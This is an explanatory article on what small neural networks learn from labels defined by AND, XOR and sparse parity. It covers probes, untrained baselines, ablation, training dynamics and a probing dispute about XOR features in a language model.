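# What small networks learn from labels defined by AND, XOR and sparse parity

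## The experimental setup and what it means for a hidden unit to encode a feature

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Researchers who want to know how the network computes those outputs have to look at the values inside it. In one line of this research, the labels follow a rule of logic. The experimenter makes up the inputs, plants a few yes-or-no properties in them (*planted features*), and works out each label from those properties with a function such as AND (both are true) or XOR (exactly one is true). After training, the experimenter checks whether the network's inner units respond to individual properties, to combinations of them, or only to the final answer.

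*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, traces the use of logical functions as test cases back to Minsky and Papert, who studied in 1969 which logical predicates a given kind of network can represent at all. The newer experiments use networks large enough to represent the rule, and the open question is which of many possible internal arrangements training produces.

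### The shared design

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest version of the setup. Each input is a string of n bits, each set independently to +1 or −1 with equal probability. A fixed rule computes the label, also +1 or −1, from only k of these bits, the *component features*. The other bits are noise, and the network is not told which bits are which. In the main experiments, n ranges from 10 to 30, k ranges from 2 to 4, and the rule is *parity*, which extends XOR to more than two bits. Parity is true when an odd number of the component features are true.

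The basic network has one hidden layer. Each *hidden unit* multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common choice, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. An older choice, tanh, maps the sum smoothly into the range from −1 to +1. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs, and its sign gives the predicted label. Without the nonlinear function, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR.

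Training starts from random weights. The *loss* is a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels, and the *gradient* is the list of slopes, one per weight, at which the loss rises when that weight increases a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer calculates the slopes on a batch of examples, takes the step, and repeats. Barak and colleagues draw a fresh batch every time, so the network has no limited training set to memorise. Other experimenters fix the training set in advance, which makes memorising possible and changes the course of learning considerably.

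The design extends easily to more than one rule. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave their networks 32-bit inputs. The first 16 bits carried a feature that a single weighted sum can extract, and the last 16 carried one that requires an XOR. This let them set how often each feature agreed with the label. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, takes a similar approach with several noisy parities, each on its own block of bits, and compares plain layered networks with Transformers, the architecture behind language models.

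These experiments use random bits because nobody has a list of the true features of photographs or text to check results against. Hermann and Lampinen chose synthetic data because an experimenter cannot control how features relate to labels in a collection of photographs such as ImageNet. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them from its activations (the values its units take) and have only indirect ways to judge the estimates.

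One experiment in that survey shows how indirect measures can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, then trained sparse autoencoders on them, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as sums of a few learned directions. When some features were much more frequent than others, two popular designs accounted for 0.71 of the variance in the activations but matched only 7 to 9% of the true directions. Without the list of true directions, researchers could have calculated the first figure but not the second. However, a result like this holds for the generator that produced the data, and Shi and colleagues warn that applying it to an ordinary trained network requires checking assumptions about features that nobody can observe directly.

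### AND and XOR as polynomials

With true coded as +1 and false as −1, the two basic rules look like this:

| a | b | a AND b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The coding has a practical advantage, which is that multiplication acquires a logical meaning. The product ab is +1 when the two bits agree and −1 when they differ, so XOR is that product with its sign reversed. AND takes four terms:

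AND(a, b) = −1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2

XOR(a, b) = −ab

Setting a = b = +1 in the formula for AND gives −1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = +1, and the other three input pairs each give −1.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) proves that every yes-or-no function of n bits has exactly one expression of this kind. The expression is a sum over all subsets of the bits, where each term is the product of the subset's bits times a number called its *Fourier coefficient*. (O'Donnell codes true as −1, which only flips some signs.) The coefficient for a subset is the average, over all inputs, of the function's value times the product of the bits in that subset. For AND and the subset {a}, the four rows of the table give +1, −1, +1 and +1, which average 1/2. For XOR and {a}, they give −1, +1, −1 and +1, which average 0.

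A Fourier coefficient is therefore a correlation, equal to the fraction of inputs on which the function agrees with the product minus the fraction on which it disagrees. Bit a agrees with AND on three of the four rows, so its coefficient is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. It agrees with XOR on two of the four rows, so its coefficient there is 0. By symmetry, b has the same coefficients. Knowing only a gives some information about AND, which is always false when a is false and equally likely to be true or false when a is true. It gives no information about XOR, which is equally likely to be true or false whatever a is.

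By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients of a yes-or-no function always add up to 1, but how that total is divided among the terms depends on the function. AND of two bits divides it equally among four terms, while XOR has all of it on the product of both bits. For an AND of k bits, every term except the constant has the coefficient 2^(1−k). Each input bit of a four-bit AND therefore has a correlation of only 1/8 with the label and matches it on 9 of the 16 inputs. This correlation shrinks as the AND gets longer but never reaches zero. Parity is hard for gradient descent because neither single bits nor partly correct guesses provide such a signal. In a parity of two or more bits, each bit has zero correlation with the label. As Barak and colleagues point out, so does the parity of any subset other than the exact set of relevant bits, even if it contains all but one of them.

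### Components, conjunctions and the label

After training, a hidden layer could hold the components, with a and b each readable separately. It could hold *conjunctions*, which are ANDs of two or more features or their negations, such as "a and not b". Or it could hold only the label, in which case two inputs with the same label produce the same activations and the values of a and b are lost.

When the rule is a single AND, an experimenter cannot tell whether a unit detects the conjunction or copies the answer, because a unit that responds exactly when both bits are true does both. Only a compound rule, which combines several conjunctions, can separate the two. XOR is one such rule, since it is equivalent to "a and not b, or b and not a". *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses longer rules built from several four-bit ANDs that share no bits, and the label is true when at least one of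 those ANDs is true.

The smallest rule of that form is "(a and b) or (c and d)", which is true on 7 of the 16 possible inputs. A network can compute it with two hidden units, one per conjunction. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) gives the general recipe for such a unit: add up the inputs, subtract a threshold just below the number of conditions, and apply ReLU. For two bits coded +1 and −1 this comes down to

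h₁ = ReLU((a + b)/2)

which is 1 when both bits are true and 0 otherwise. A negated feature gets a negative weight, so "a and not b" is ReLU((a − b)/2). With h₂ built in the same way from c and d, the output h₁ + h₂ − 1/2 is positive exactly when the rule is true.

A property is *linearly decodable* from the hidden layer if a readout that thresholds a weighted sum of the hidden units' activations can recover it. The table shows how many of the 16 inputs the best such readout would classify correctly for each of three idealised layers.

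| The hidden layer holds | a | a AND b | the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four components | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| the two conjunctions | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| the label only | 11 | 13 | 16 |

The top row shows that the conjunction "a and b" is perfectly readable from a layer in which no unit computes it, because a weighted sum with a threshold can compute a single AND. The label is not quite readable. It is true when only a and b are true and when only c and d are true, but false when only a and c are true and when only b and d are true. Within each of these two pairs of inputs, every bit is true exactly once, so any weighted sum of the four bits has the same total over both pairs. No threshold can therefore separate the first pair from the second.

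So if a network with one hidden layer has fitted this rule, its hidden layer must encode more than the components. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units with a threshold at zero, so the label has to be linearly decodable from those units. The experimenter has to measure what else the layer encodes, since trained layers seldom match any single row of the table.

### Weights and responses of single units

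The most direct evidence that a hidden unit encodes a feature comes from its weights and responses. A unit that detects "a and not b" should have a large positive weight from a, a large negative weight from b, and weights near zero from all other inputs. Its response should be high when the conjunction holds and flat elsewhere. In a small experiment with 10 input bits, one can check this on all 1,024 possible inputs.

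*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) counted how many hidden units in ordinary networks, trained on complete truth tables, take only two values across all inputs. Roughly 10% did in the first hidden layer, and about 20% did on average across all hidden layers. The rest have graded responses and don't correspond to any obvious yes-or-no feature.

A layer can also hold features cleanly without giving any of them its own unit. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a rotation. If one unit's value is a + b and another's is a − b, both units respond to both features, and someone who inspects them one at a time will find neither a nor b. Both features can still be recovered, because the sum of the two values is 2a and their difference is 2b. Inspecting units can therefore show that a particular unit responds to a conjunction, but it is much less reliable for showing that a feature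 is absent.

### Linear probes and the untrained baseline

A *linear probe* predicts a property, such as the value of a, from all the hidden units in a layer. To build one, the experimenter freezes the trained network, records the hidden activations on many inputs, and fits a separate weighted sum and threshold to them. The probe's score on inputs not used for fitting measures how linearly decodable the property is. Barez and colleagues date the method's heyday to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to find which facts about a sentence they could extract from the activations of language networks.

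A probe can read a property from a layer that hasn't learned it, so its score is usually compared with an *untrained baseline*, the score of the same probe on the same network with its initial random weights. Hermann and Lampinen measured this baseline on AlexNet, an image-classification network, using pictures of large letters made up of small letters. Before the network was trained, probes on its last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. They therefore count a feature as enhanced when training raises its score above the untrained baseline and as suppressed when training lowers it below that baseline.

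In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes read a molecule's drug-likeness almost as well from an untrained baseline as from the trained network. The network assembles molecules step by step, and the probes scored 0.586 on its activations after training and 0.581 on those of the untrained version. Only the trained network produced good molecules, so training had changed it, but these probes could not detect the change. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making such comparisons routine for every method that explains a network. Its title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found activity related to human emotions. The paper also proposes milder variants, such as randomising only some layers or using a partly trained network, which help to locate where a property becomes readable.

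A poor score is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues work through a case in which a single hidden value stores two features as their difference, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is rarely 1 and otherwise 0. Reading positive values of h as f₁ and negative values as f₂ recovers both features almost perfectly, and recovery improves as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that a feature is not linearly decodable.

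This limitation matters less than it may seem for networks with one hidden layer, because the output depends on the hidden units only through a weighted sum. For the same reason, a probe for the label is nearly pointless once the network solves the task, since it is guaranteed to succeed. The informative probes are for features the network was never trained to output: the components, the conjunctions, and combinations of the bits unrelated to the label.

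### Removing or altering units

An experimenter can find a feature by examining weights or using probes, but has to intervene on the network to determine whether the output depends on that feature. *Ablation* means setting a unit to zero, or to its average value, and checking which outputs change. Other interventions replace a unit's value with the one it takes on a different input.

A planted rule makes ablation an unusually precise test, because we know in advance which inputs the network should get wrong. In the two-unit network for "(a and b) or (c and d)", setting h₁ to zero must flip the answer on the three inputs where a and b are both true but c and d are not, and leave the other thirteen answers unchanged. If ablating the unit in a trained network causes errors on other inputs, the unit was doing something other than detecting "a and b", even if its weights fit that description.

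Experiments on larger networks show that a probe can decode information that the network's output doesn't depend on, and that the output can depend on information that a probe decodes poorly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) altered the features that a probe relied on, with randomly chosen features as a control. Altering many of the probe's features changed its output but not the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the positions that represent objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

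The way a probe is fitted can partly explain why its direction predicts a feature well but has little effect when one intervenes on it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find such directions. It proposes choosing the strength of the penalty by the effect of interventions instead of by accuracy.

Ablation can also miss features that a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this to redundancy, since removing one of several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour changes nothing. If we add a second copy of h₁ to the toy network, its output becomes h₁ + h₁′ + h₂ − 1/2. Setting either copy alone to zero then changes no answer on any of the 16 inputs, but setting both to zero produces the three errors. An experimenter who tests units one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the network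 doesn't use "a and b".

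## XOR of two bits: units that detect conjunctions

More than one set of hand-chosen weights computes XOR exactly. The resulting networks' outputs match on every input, but the networks differ in whether the two input bits can still be read from the hidden layer.

### Solutions worked by hand

The first solution uses the +1/−1 coding and four ReLU units that add no constant to their sums:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

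h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Each unit is active on only one input, so it detects one conjunction: "x₁ and x₂" for h₃, "not x₁ and not x₂" for h₄, "x₁ and not x₂" for h₁, and "x₂ and not x₁" for h₂. The output (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)/2 equals the label.

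LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, describe this as the smallest optimal network of its type. Without added constants, the network needs at least four units. The inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) are negatives of each other, so a unit with a positive sum on one has a negative sum on the other and outputs zero there. Each of these two inputs therefore needs its own unit with a positive output weight. By the same argument, the other two inputs each need their own unit with a negative output weight.

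None of the four units computes x₁, yet a weighted sum recovers it. ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) always equals z, so h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and h₃ − h₄ = x₁ + x₂. Adding the two equations and halving gives

x₁ = (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄)/2

A linear probe for x₁ would therefore score 100%, as would a probe for any of the other 15 yes-or-no functions of the two bits. Exactly one unit in this layer is active on each input, so a probe's weights can set the result for each input separately.

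The second solution codes true as 1 and false as 0, and it needs only two units:

g₁ = ReLU(a + b)

g₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

XOR = g₁ − 2g₂

| a | b | g₁ | g₂ | g₁ − 2g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In this layer, g₁ counts the true bits and g₂ computes their AND, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activations. No readout can tell them apart, and the best guess at a is right on three of the four inputs. The textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) works through this example and describes the two inputs as collapsing into a single point, in a passage that Cinar and Gaussier (2017) quote in their lecture slides.

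A layer can also consist entirely of conjunction detectors and still lose the bits. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, give a two-unit solution whose simplest form is

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) − 1/2

This is positive if and only if exactly one bit is true. Both units output zero on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so here those two cannot be told apart from the units' outputs, and a can again be recovered on only three of the four inputs.

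All three networks fit the labels perfectly, so computing XOR doesn't determine whether a network's hidden layer still represents the component features. Finding that out requires examining the trained weights.

### Training with one or two hidden units

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985; published as a book chapter in 1986) reported XOR as its first test of backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes for weights leading into hidden units. The inputs were coded 0 and 1, and the units applied the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

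"Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation" describes a network with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, which learned XOR after 558 passes through the four input pairs. The hidden unit had a weight of −6.4 from each input and was active only when both were 0, so it detected the conjunction "neither input is 1". That unit alone could not distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), but the direct connections carried both bits to the output.

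Their other design had two hidden units and no direct connections. In hundreds of runs across both designs, Rumelhart and his co-authors saw only two failures, both with two hidden units. The failed networks answered correctly on (0, 0) and (1, 0) but gave 0.5 on the other two inputs, because the second bit switched on both hidden units and their effects on the output cancelled. They call this a *local minimum*, a set of weights that no small change improves although better weights exist. More training at a learning rate of 0.25 only made the weights larger, but a rate of 0.5 or more let the network escape the minimum.

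Yves Chauvin, a student in the same laboratory, varied the number of hidden units H and found that the average number of presentations needed to solve the task was about

P = 280 − 33 log₂ H

The formula gives about 245 with two units and about 120 with 32, and it held up to roughly 40 units. Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that local minima were rare, but they did not count the runs of the two designs separately and wrote that they did not know how often such failures occurred.

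Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained the two-unit sigmoid design again and published the weights. The first hidden unit has a weight of −6.05 from both inputs, and the second has −4.23 from one and −4.24 from the other. With the published constants, the first unit's activation is 0.91 when both bits are false and at most 0.02 otherwise, so it detects when neither bit is true. The second unit's activation is 1.00, 0.89 or 0.10 when zero, one or two bits are true, so it detects when the bits are not both true. Both units depend almost entirely on the number of true bits. Their activations on (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ by about 0.001, so the network has effectively merged those inputs, as in the second solution above.

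Gradient descent does not have to produce units that merge the two bits. When Yang and colleagues instead changed the weights at random and kept only the changes that lowered the loss, one of the solutions had units for "b and not a" and "a and not b". The starting weights in the gradient descent run may have favoured merging. They were all positive and below 0.1, so the two bits initially had nearly the same effect on each unit.

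For about 70,000 updates in that run, the output stayed near 0.5 on every input, and the squared-error loss stayed near 0.25. The two hidden units had nearly equal activations throughout, so the network behaved as if it had only one, and a network with one hidden unit and no direct connections from input to output cannot compute XOR. The loss dropped when the two units' activations separated. Rumelhart and his co-authors had already described the extreme case, in which hidden units that start with identical weights receive identical updates and can never separate. Training starts from random weights to avoid this.

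An informal LessWrong post, *investigating basin volume with xor networks*, gives some further evidence that sigmoid networks merge the bits. Its authors trained a two-unit network 100 times. It rarely got all four inputs right, and most often got three. The successful runs all had the same structure, with one hidden unit for "not both" and one for "neither". The authors suspected that poor starting weights caused the failures. A hundred runs with one set-up are limited evidence, but the structure matches the one in Yang, Arora and Bachmann's weights.

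### Why more units help

Two-unit networks failed much more often in some later experiments than in those of 1985. Frankle and Carbin trained 1,000 networks of each size for 10,000 steps each, using ReLU hidden units and small random starting weights. The table shows the percentage that classified all four inputs correctly and the percentage whose loss reached zero.

| Hidden units | All four correct | Zero loss |
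|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Part of the difference from 1985 probably comes from the choice of unit. A ReLU unit whose sum is negative on every input has zero slope and stops changing, whereas a sigmoid unit always has some slope.

To find out whether the larger networks needed all their units, Frankle and Carbin removed units from trained ten-unit networks, two at a time, choosing which to keep by how much they mattered after training. After each removal, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained the network again. In 91.5% of runs, the final two-unit network classified all four inputs correctly, compared with 49.1% for two-unit networks with fresh random weights. This shows that two units are enough if they start with suitable weights, and that a larger network is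 more likely to contain such a pair.

The LessWrong post reports a similar result on a smaller scale. With a third hidden unit, the network got all four inputs right on the first attempt. In about 70% of 20 such networks, the authors could delete one hidden unit without changing any answer. In at least one of the others, two units computed the same function and each supplied half of the output weight. Deleting either one broke the network, but doubling the remaining unit's output weight repaired it.

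*The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that the number of local minima in the loss grows rapidly with the size of the network, so extra units do not help by reducing that number. This is compatible with the higher success rates of larger networks, because the count doesn't show how many of the minima are bad or how often training ends in one.

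Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, prove a result linking the failures to the starting weights. Their network has 2k ReLU units and no bias terms. The output weights are fixed at +1 for half the units and −1 for the other half. Gradient descent trains only the weights into the units, using all four inputs at every step. The label is +1 when the bits agree, which is XOR with its sign reversed.

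The smallest network of this form that can represent the rule has four units. Its two positive units have to cover (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A random unit is active on exactly one of these opposite inputs, with equal probability, so half the time both units start active on the same input. The same holds for the two negative units and the other pair of inputs, so the probability that all four inputs are covered at the start is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that if any input is not covered at the start, the trained network gets at least one input wrong. Training therefore fails at least 75% of the time.

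By the same calculation, the chance that at least one input is uncovered is 23% with 8 units and 1.6% with 16. Their proof requires k > 16, or more than 32 units, and shows that training then succeeds with a probability of at least 99.7%. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) describes the same problem for four noisy clusters of points arranged like XOR. Four random units often leave a cluster uncovered, while ten are more likely to cover all of them.

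The proof also gives the final weights. Each unit's weights move towards the input pattern that activated it at the start, so a wide network ends with many near-copies of the four conjunction detectors h₁ to h₄. This is the first solution worked out by hand, in which x₁ and x₂ remain linearly decodable.

However, the network's design had already ruled out the merging seen in Yang, Arora and Bachmann's experiment. Without added constants, a ReLU unit can have the same activation on (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) only if its sum is zero on both. If every unit did this, the network would output zero on both inputs and classify neither. The sigmoid networks had constants, so they could give the two inputs the same activations.

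In a second task, Brutzkus and Globerson tested whether wider networks also do better on inputs outside the training set. Each input was a list of bit pairs, and the label was positive if at least one pair had matching bits. The network applied the same units to every pair and kept each unit's largest response. Small networks could fit the training set while detecting only some of the patterns, and then made mistakes on new inputs. Wider networks detected more of the patterns and had lower test error, even among networks with no training errors.

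### Two relevant bits among many

The networks discussed so far received only the two bits that determine the label. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) analyses the harder case in which these two bits are hidden among d random bits. The label is −x₁x₂, so this is Barak and colleagues' parity task with k = 2.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and it outputs the average of the units' activations, each multiplied by its output weight. Many earlier proofs trained the two layers one after the other or altered the algorithm in some other way. Glasgow proves that ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), training both layers at once on fresh batches, brings the loss on new data toward zero as d grows. This takes about d times a power of log d examples.

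For comparison, a network whose weights barely move from their starting values needs on the order of d² examples. It can only combine the random features it started with, so the reduction in examples comes from changing those features. Glasgow calls the result near-optimal among *rotationally invariant* algorithms, which would work equally well if the input axes were rotated. An algorithm that tested every pair of bits could succeed with far fewer examples, because it would use the fact that the label depends on two individual coordinates.

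#### Phase 1: finding the signal

At the start of training, all the weights are small, so the output is close to zero on every input. The slope of the loss then depends on the label and hardly at all on the other units, so each unit changes almost independently.

To track how a unit's input weights change, we can split them into three parts: a component along x₁ − x₂, a component along x₁ + x₂, and the weights on the noise bits. For a unit with a positive output weight, x₁ − x₂ is the signal direction, because the unit should respond when the bits differ. For a unit with a negative output weight, the signal direction is x₁ + x₂. In each case, the other of these two directions is the opposing direction.

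Neither relevant bit correlates with the label, but the signal part still grows because ReLU switches units on for some inputs and off for others. Two inputs with the same noise bits but opposite values of both x₁ and x₂ have the same label, since reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged. If the noise contributes more to the unit's sum than the two relevant bits do, the unit is active on both inputs or on neither, and their effects on its relevant weights cancel. If the relevant bits contribute more, the unit is active only on the input that matches its current weights, so the effect does not cancel.

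The second case is rare at first, because the relevant part makes up only about 1/√d of a random weight vector. Its probability is proportional to the size of that part, so the larger the part already is, the faster it changes. With the output weight about as large as the input weight vector, as it is at the start, each step changes the expected sizes approximately as follows:

new signal part = (1 + η/√(2π)) × old signal part

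new opposing part = (1 − η/√(2π)) × old opposing part

The signal part therefore grows exponentially. With d = 10,000, it starts at about a hundredth of the length of the weight vector, and a hundredfold increase at this rate takes about 11.5/η steps. With d = 1,000,000, it starts at about a thousandth, and a thousandfold increase takes about 17/η steps. The number of steps grows with log d, although the initial signal shrinks as 1/√d.

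A positive unit can grow towards x₁ − x₂ or x₂ − x₁, depending on which side it started on, and a negative unit can likewise grow towards x₁ + x₂ or −x₁ − x₂. These are the four conjunction directions of h₁ to h₄. By the end of the phase, for each direction, at least a tenth of all units have a large signal part, though many other units may have learned nothing useful.

#### Phase 2: strengthening and balancing

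Once the signal parts dominate, the network's output depends mostly on the two relevant bits. In a unit that has learned the signal, the input and output weights then speed up each other's growth. Units that haven't learned it grow no faster than those for the weakest of the four conjunctions, so they never contribute much to the output. Only a fraction of the units therefore need to learn a feature.

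The loss also evens out the four groups of units, because its slope is steepest for the conjunction that the network classifies with the least confidence, which makes the units for that conjunction grow fastest. This second phase takes on the order of log log d/η steps, far fewer than the first, and by its end the network classifies all four combinations correctly and with high confidence.

This argument relies on training the output weights. If they all stayed at the same size, the input weights would grow only linearly, and units without the signal might grow as fast as the others. Glasgow notes that the proof would then break down, but this doesn't show that training would fail. Brutzkus and Globerson could fix the output weights in their proof because their inputs contained no noise bits.

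#### Assumptions and limits

The theorem holds for sufficiently large d, with a constant C that Glasgow does not calculate, so we can't use it to predict how many examples a network with 30 input bits would need. The starting weights and the learning rate must be small, and the number of units must be between a certain power of log d and d^C. Each batch must consist of fresh examples, and its size must exceed d by a factor of a power of log d. Whether the result holds for batches of a single example is an open question.

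The proof requires the inputs to be independent random bits. Glasgow expects the first phase to extend to inputs drawn from a bell curve but does not know how to extend the second, because a large imbalance among the four groups could make the signal grow in the wrong direction. The proof covers only classification, where the output needs the right sign and a large enough size. Matching exact numerical values on continuous inputs would require more varied units than four directions provide. The proof also assumes that no other bit carries information about the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar drop this assumption by correlating a third bit with the label.

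## Functions that can be read from a layer that never learned them

A linear probe can recover XOR from a hidden layer whose weights are still random, and the reason is geometric. If we plot the four possible pairs of bits as the corners of a square, a straight line can separate the true inputs from the false ones for 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits. The exceptions are XOR and its negation, whose true inputs sit at opposite corners. However we rearrange the four points within the plane, there is at least one way of splitting them that a straight line can't produce.

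In three dimensions this restriction disappears, as long as the four points don't all lie in one plane. A weighted sum of three coordinates plus a constant has four adjustable numbers, enough to give each of the four points any value, so a flat boundary can produce every split.

### Three untrained units

Nonlinear units supply the extra dimension. Here are three ReLU units with the sort of weights that a random start might give:

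h₁ = ReLU(0.5a + 1.2b)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.8a + 0.3b)

h₃ = ReLU(0.9a − 0.6b)

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₂ + h₃ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

No single unit here detects XOR, but h₂ + h₃ is at least 1.1 when the bits differ and at most 0.5 when they agree, so a threshold of 0.8 recovers XOR exactly. Thresholds on single units recover other functions, such as a (h₃ > 0.15), b (h₁ > 0.35) and a AND b (h₁ > 1.2).

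Most random draws would work too. Each unit of this kind is active on two of the four inputs, one from each pair of opposites. With three or more units, all 16 functions are readable unless every unit is active on the same two inputs, which leaves the layer's output all zeros for both of the others. For n units with weights drawn from a bell curve around zero, the probability of this failure is 4 × (1/4)ⁿ, or about 6% for three units and 1.6% for four. Brutzkus and Globerson's four-unit networks failed far more often, but their output weights were fixed, while a probe's can be fitted.

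We can also write down how much XOR each unit contains:

ReLU(w₁a + w₂b) = ½(w₁a + w₂b) + ½(L + s·S·ab)

Here L and S are the larger and smaller of |w₁| and |w₂|, and s is +1 if the two weights have the same sign and −1 if they don't. Since XOR is −ab, the output of every unit with two nonzero weights includes an XOR term. Across a wide random layer, the ab term is about 0.60 times as strong as the term for a single bit.

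That ratio holds only when the two bits are the layer's only inputs. Noise bits lower it, for the reason given in Glasgow's analysis. With d random input bits, it falls to roughly 0.8/√d, which is 0.08 for 100 bits. XOR is then one weak signal among many, and a probe needs more units and examples to find it.

### XORs in a language model

This became important in a dispute about methods that search a language model's activations for its knowledge without using labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that these methods seem to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. One of them, contrast-consistent search, takes each question in two versions, one answered "true" and one answered "false", and looks for a probe that gives opposite outputs on the two. When the researchers added the word "banana" to the end of half the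 questions and "shed" to the end of the rest, the method sometimes produced a classifier for the added word instead of for the truth.

This was puzzling because the method requires a probe whose output flips between the two versions of a question, and a probe for "banana" gives the same output on both. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, explained that the probe had found the XOR of "ends in banana" and "answered false", which does flip. When the method combines the two outputs into a verdict on the question, the verdict depends only on "banana".

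The explanation works only if the model represents the XOR linearly. Shah thought this plausible because a network with separate directions for a, b and a XOR b can compute any function of the two bits as a weighted sum. He guessed that the pattern would recur elsewhere but didn't claim it for every pair of features.

Another interpretability researcher thought even this was very unlikely and ran experiments in January 2024 to disprove it. The experiments used true and false statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements contained the word "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". The probes took as input the 5,120 activation values at layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, at the final full stop of each statement.

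The probe for the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was perfectly or almost perfectly accurate on statements not used to fit it, although the model has no obvious use for that combination. Other pairs of features gave the same result, including a pair tested on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Subtracting each group's average activation from the statements with and without "not" removed all linear trace of "not" itself, but its XORs with the other features could still be read. The researcher conceded that Shah had been right.

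In a control experiment, the researcher shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which erased what the model had learned but kept the overall sizes of the weights. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%. A probe can reach 75% by predicting "a or b", which agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations. So training had made the XOR more readable in this model, unlike in the three-unit layer.

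The evidence has weaknesses. The probes fit 5,120 weights to about 2,400 statements, and some scored well below 50% on the shuffled model. The researcher attributed these low scores to the small dataset. For instance, if the statements about India in the fitting portion happen to be mostly true, those left for testing will be mostly false. Someone else ran a similar experiment on a different model with product reviews and got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy passed 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

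#### Candidate explanations

Shah divided the possible explanations into those in which the XOR is useful to the model and those in which it is a by-product of other computations. It is easy to argue that an XOR with "not" is useful, because adding "not" to a statement flips its truth value, but harder to argue this for the XOR of "true" and "banana". One suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations before the model has determined which ones the text requires.

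The simplest by-product explanation is interference. If the model computes feature a slightly differently when b is present, perhaps because the two share some units, a probe can use the difference to recover the XOR. The researcher who ran the experiments favored a related explanation, that the model computes many useful features which each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, and a probe adds up these weak signals. This fits the failure of the shuffled model, which computes nothing useful. However, near-perfect accuracy would require many such features or very clean ones.

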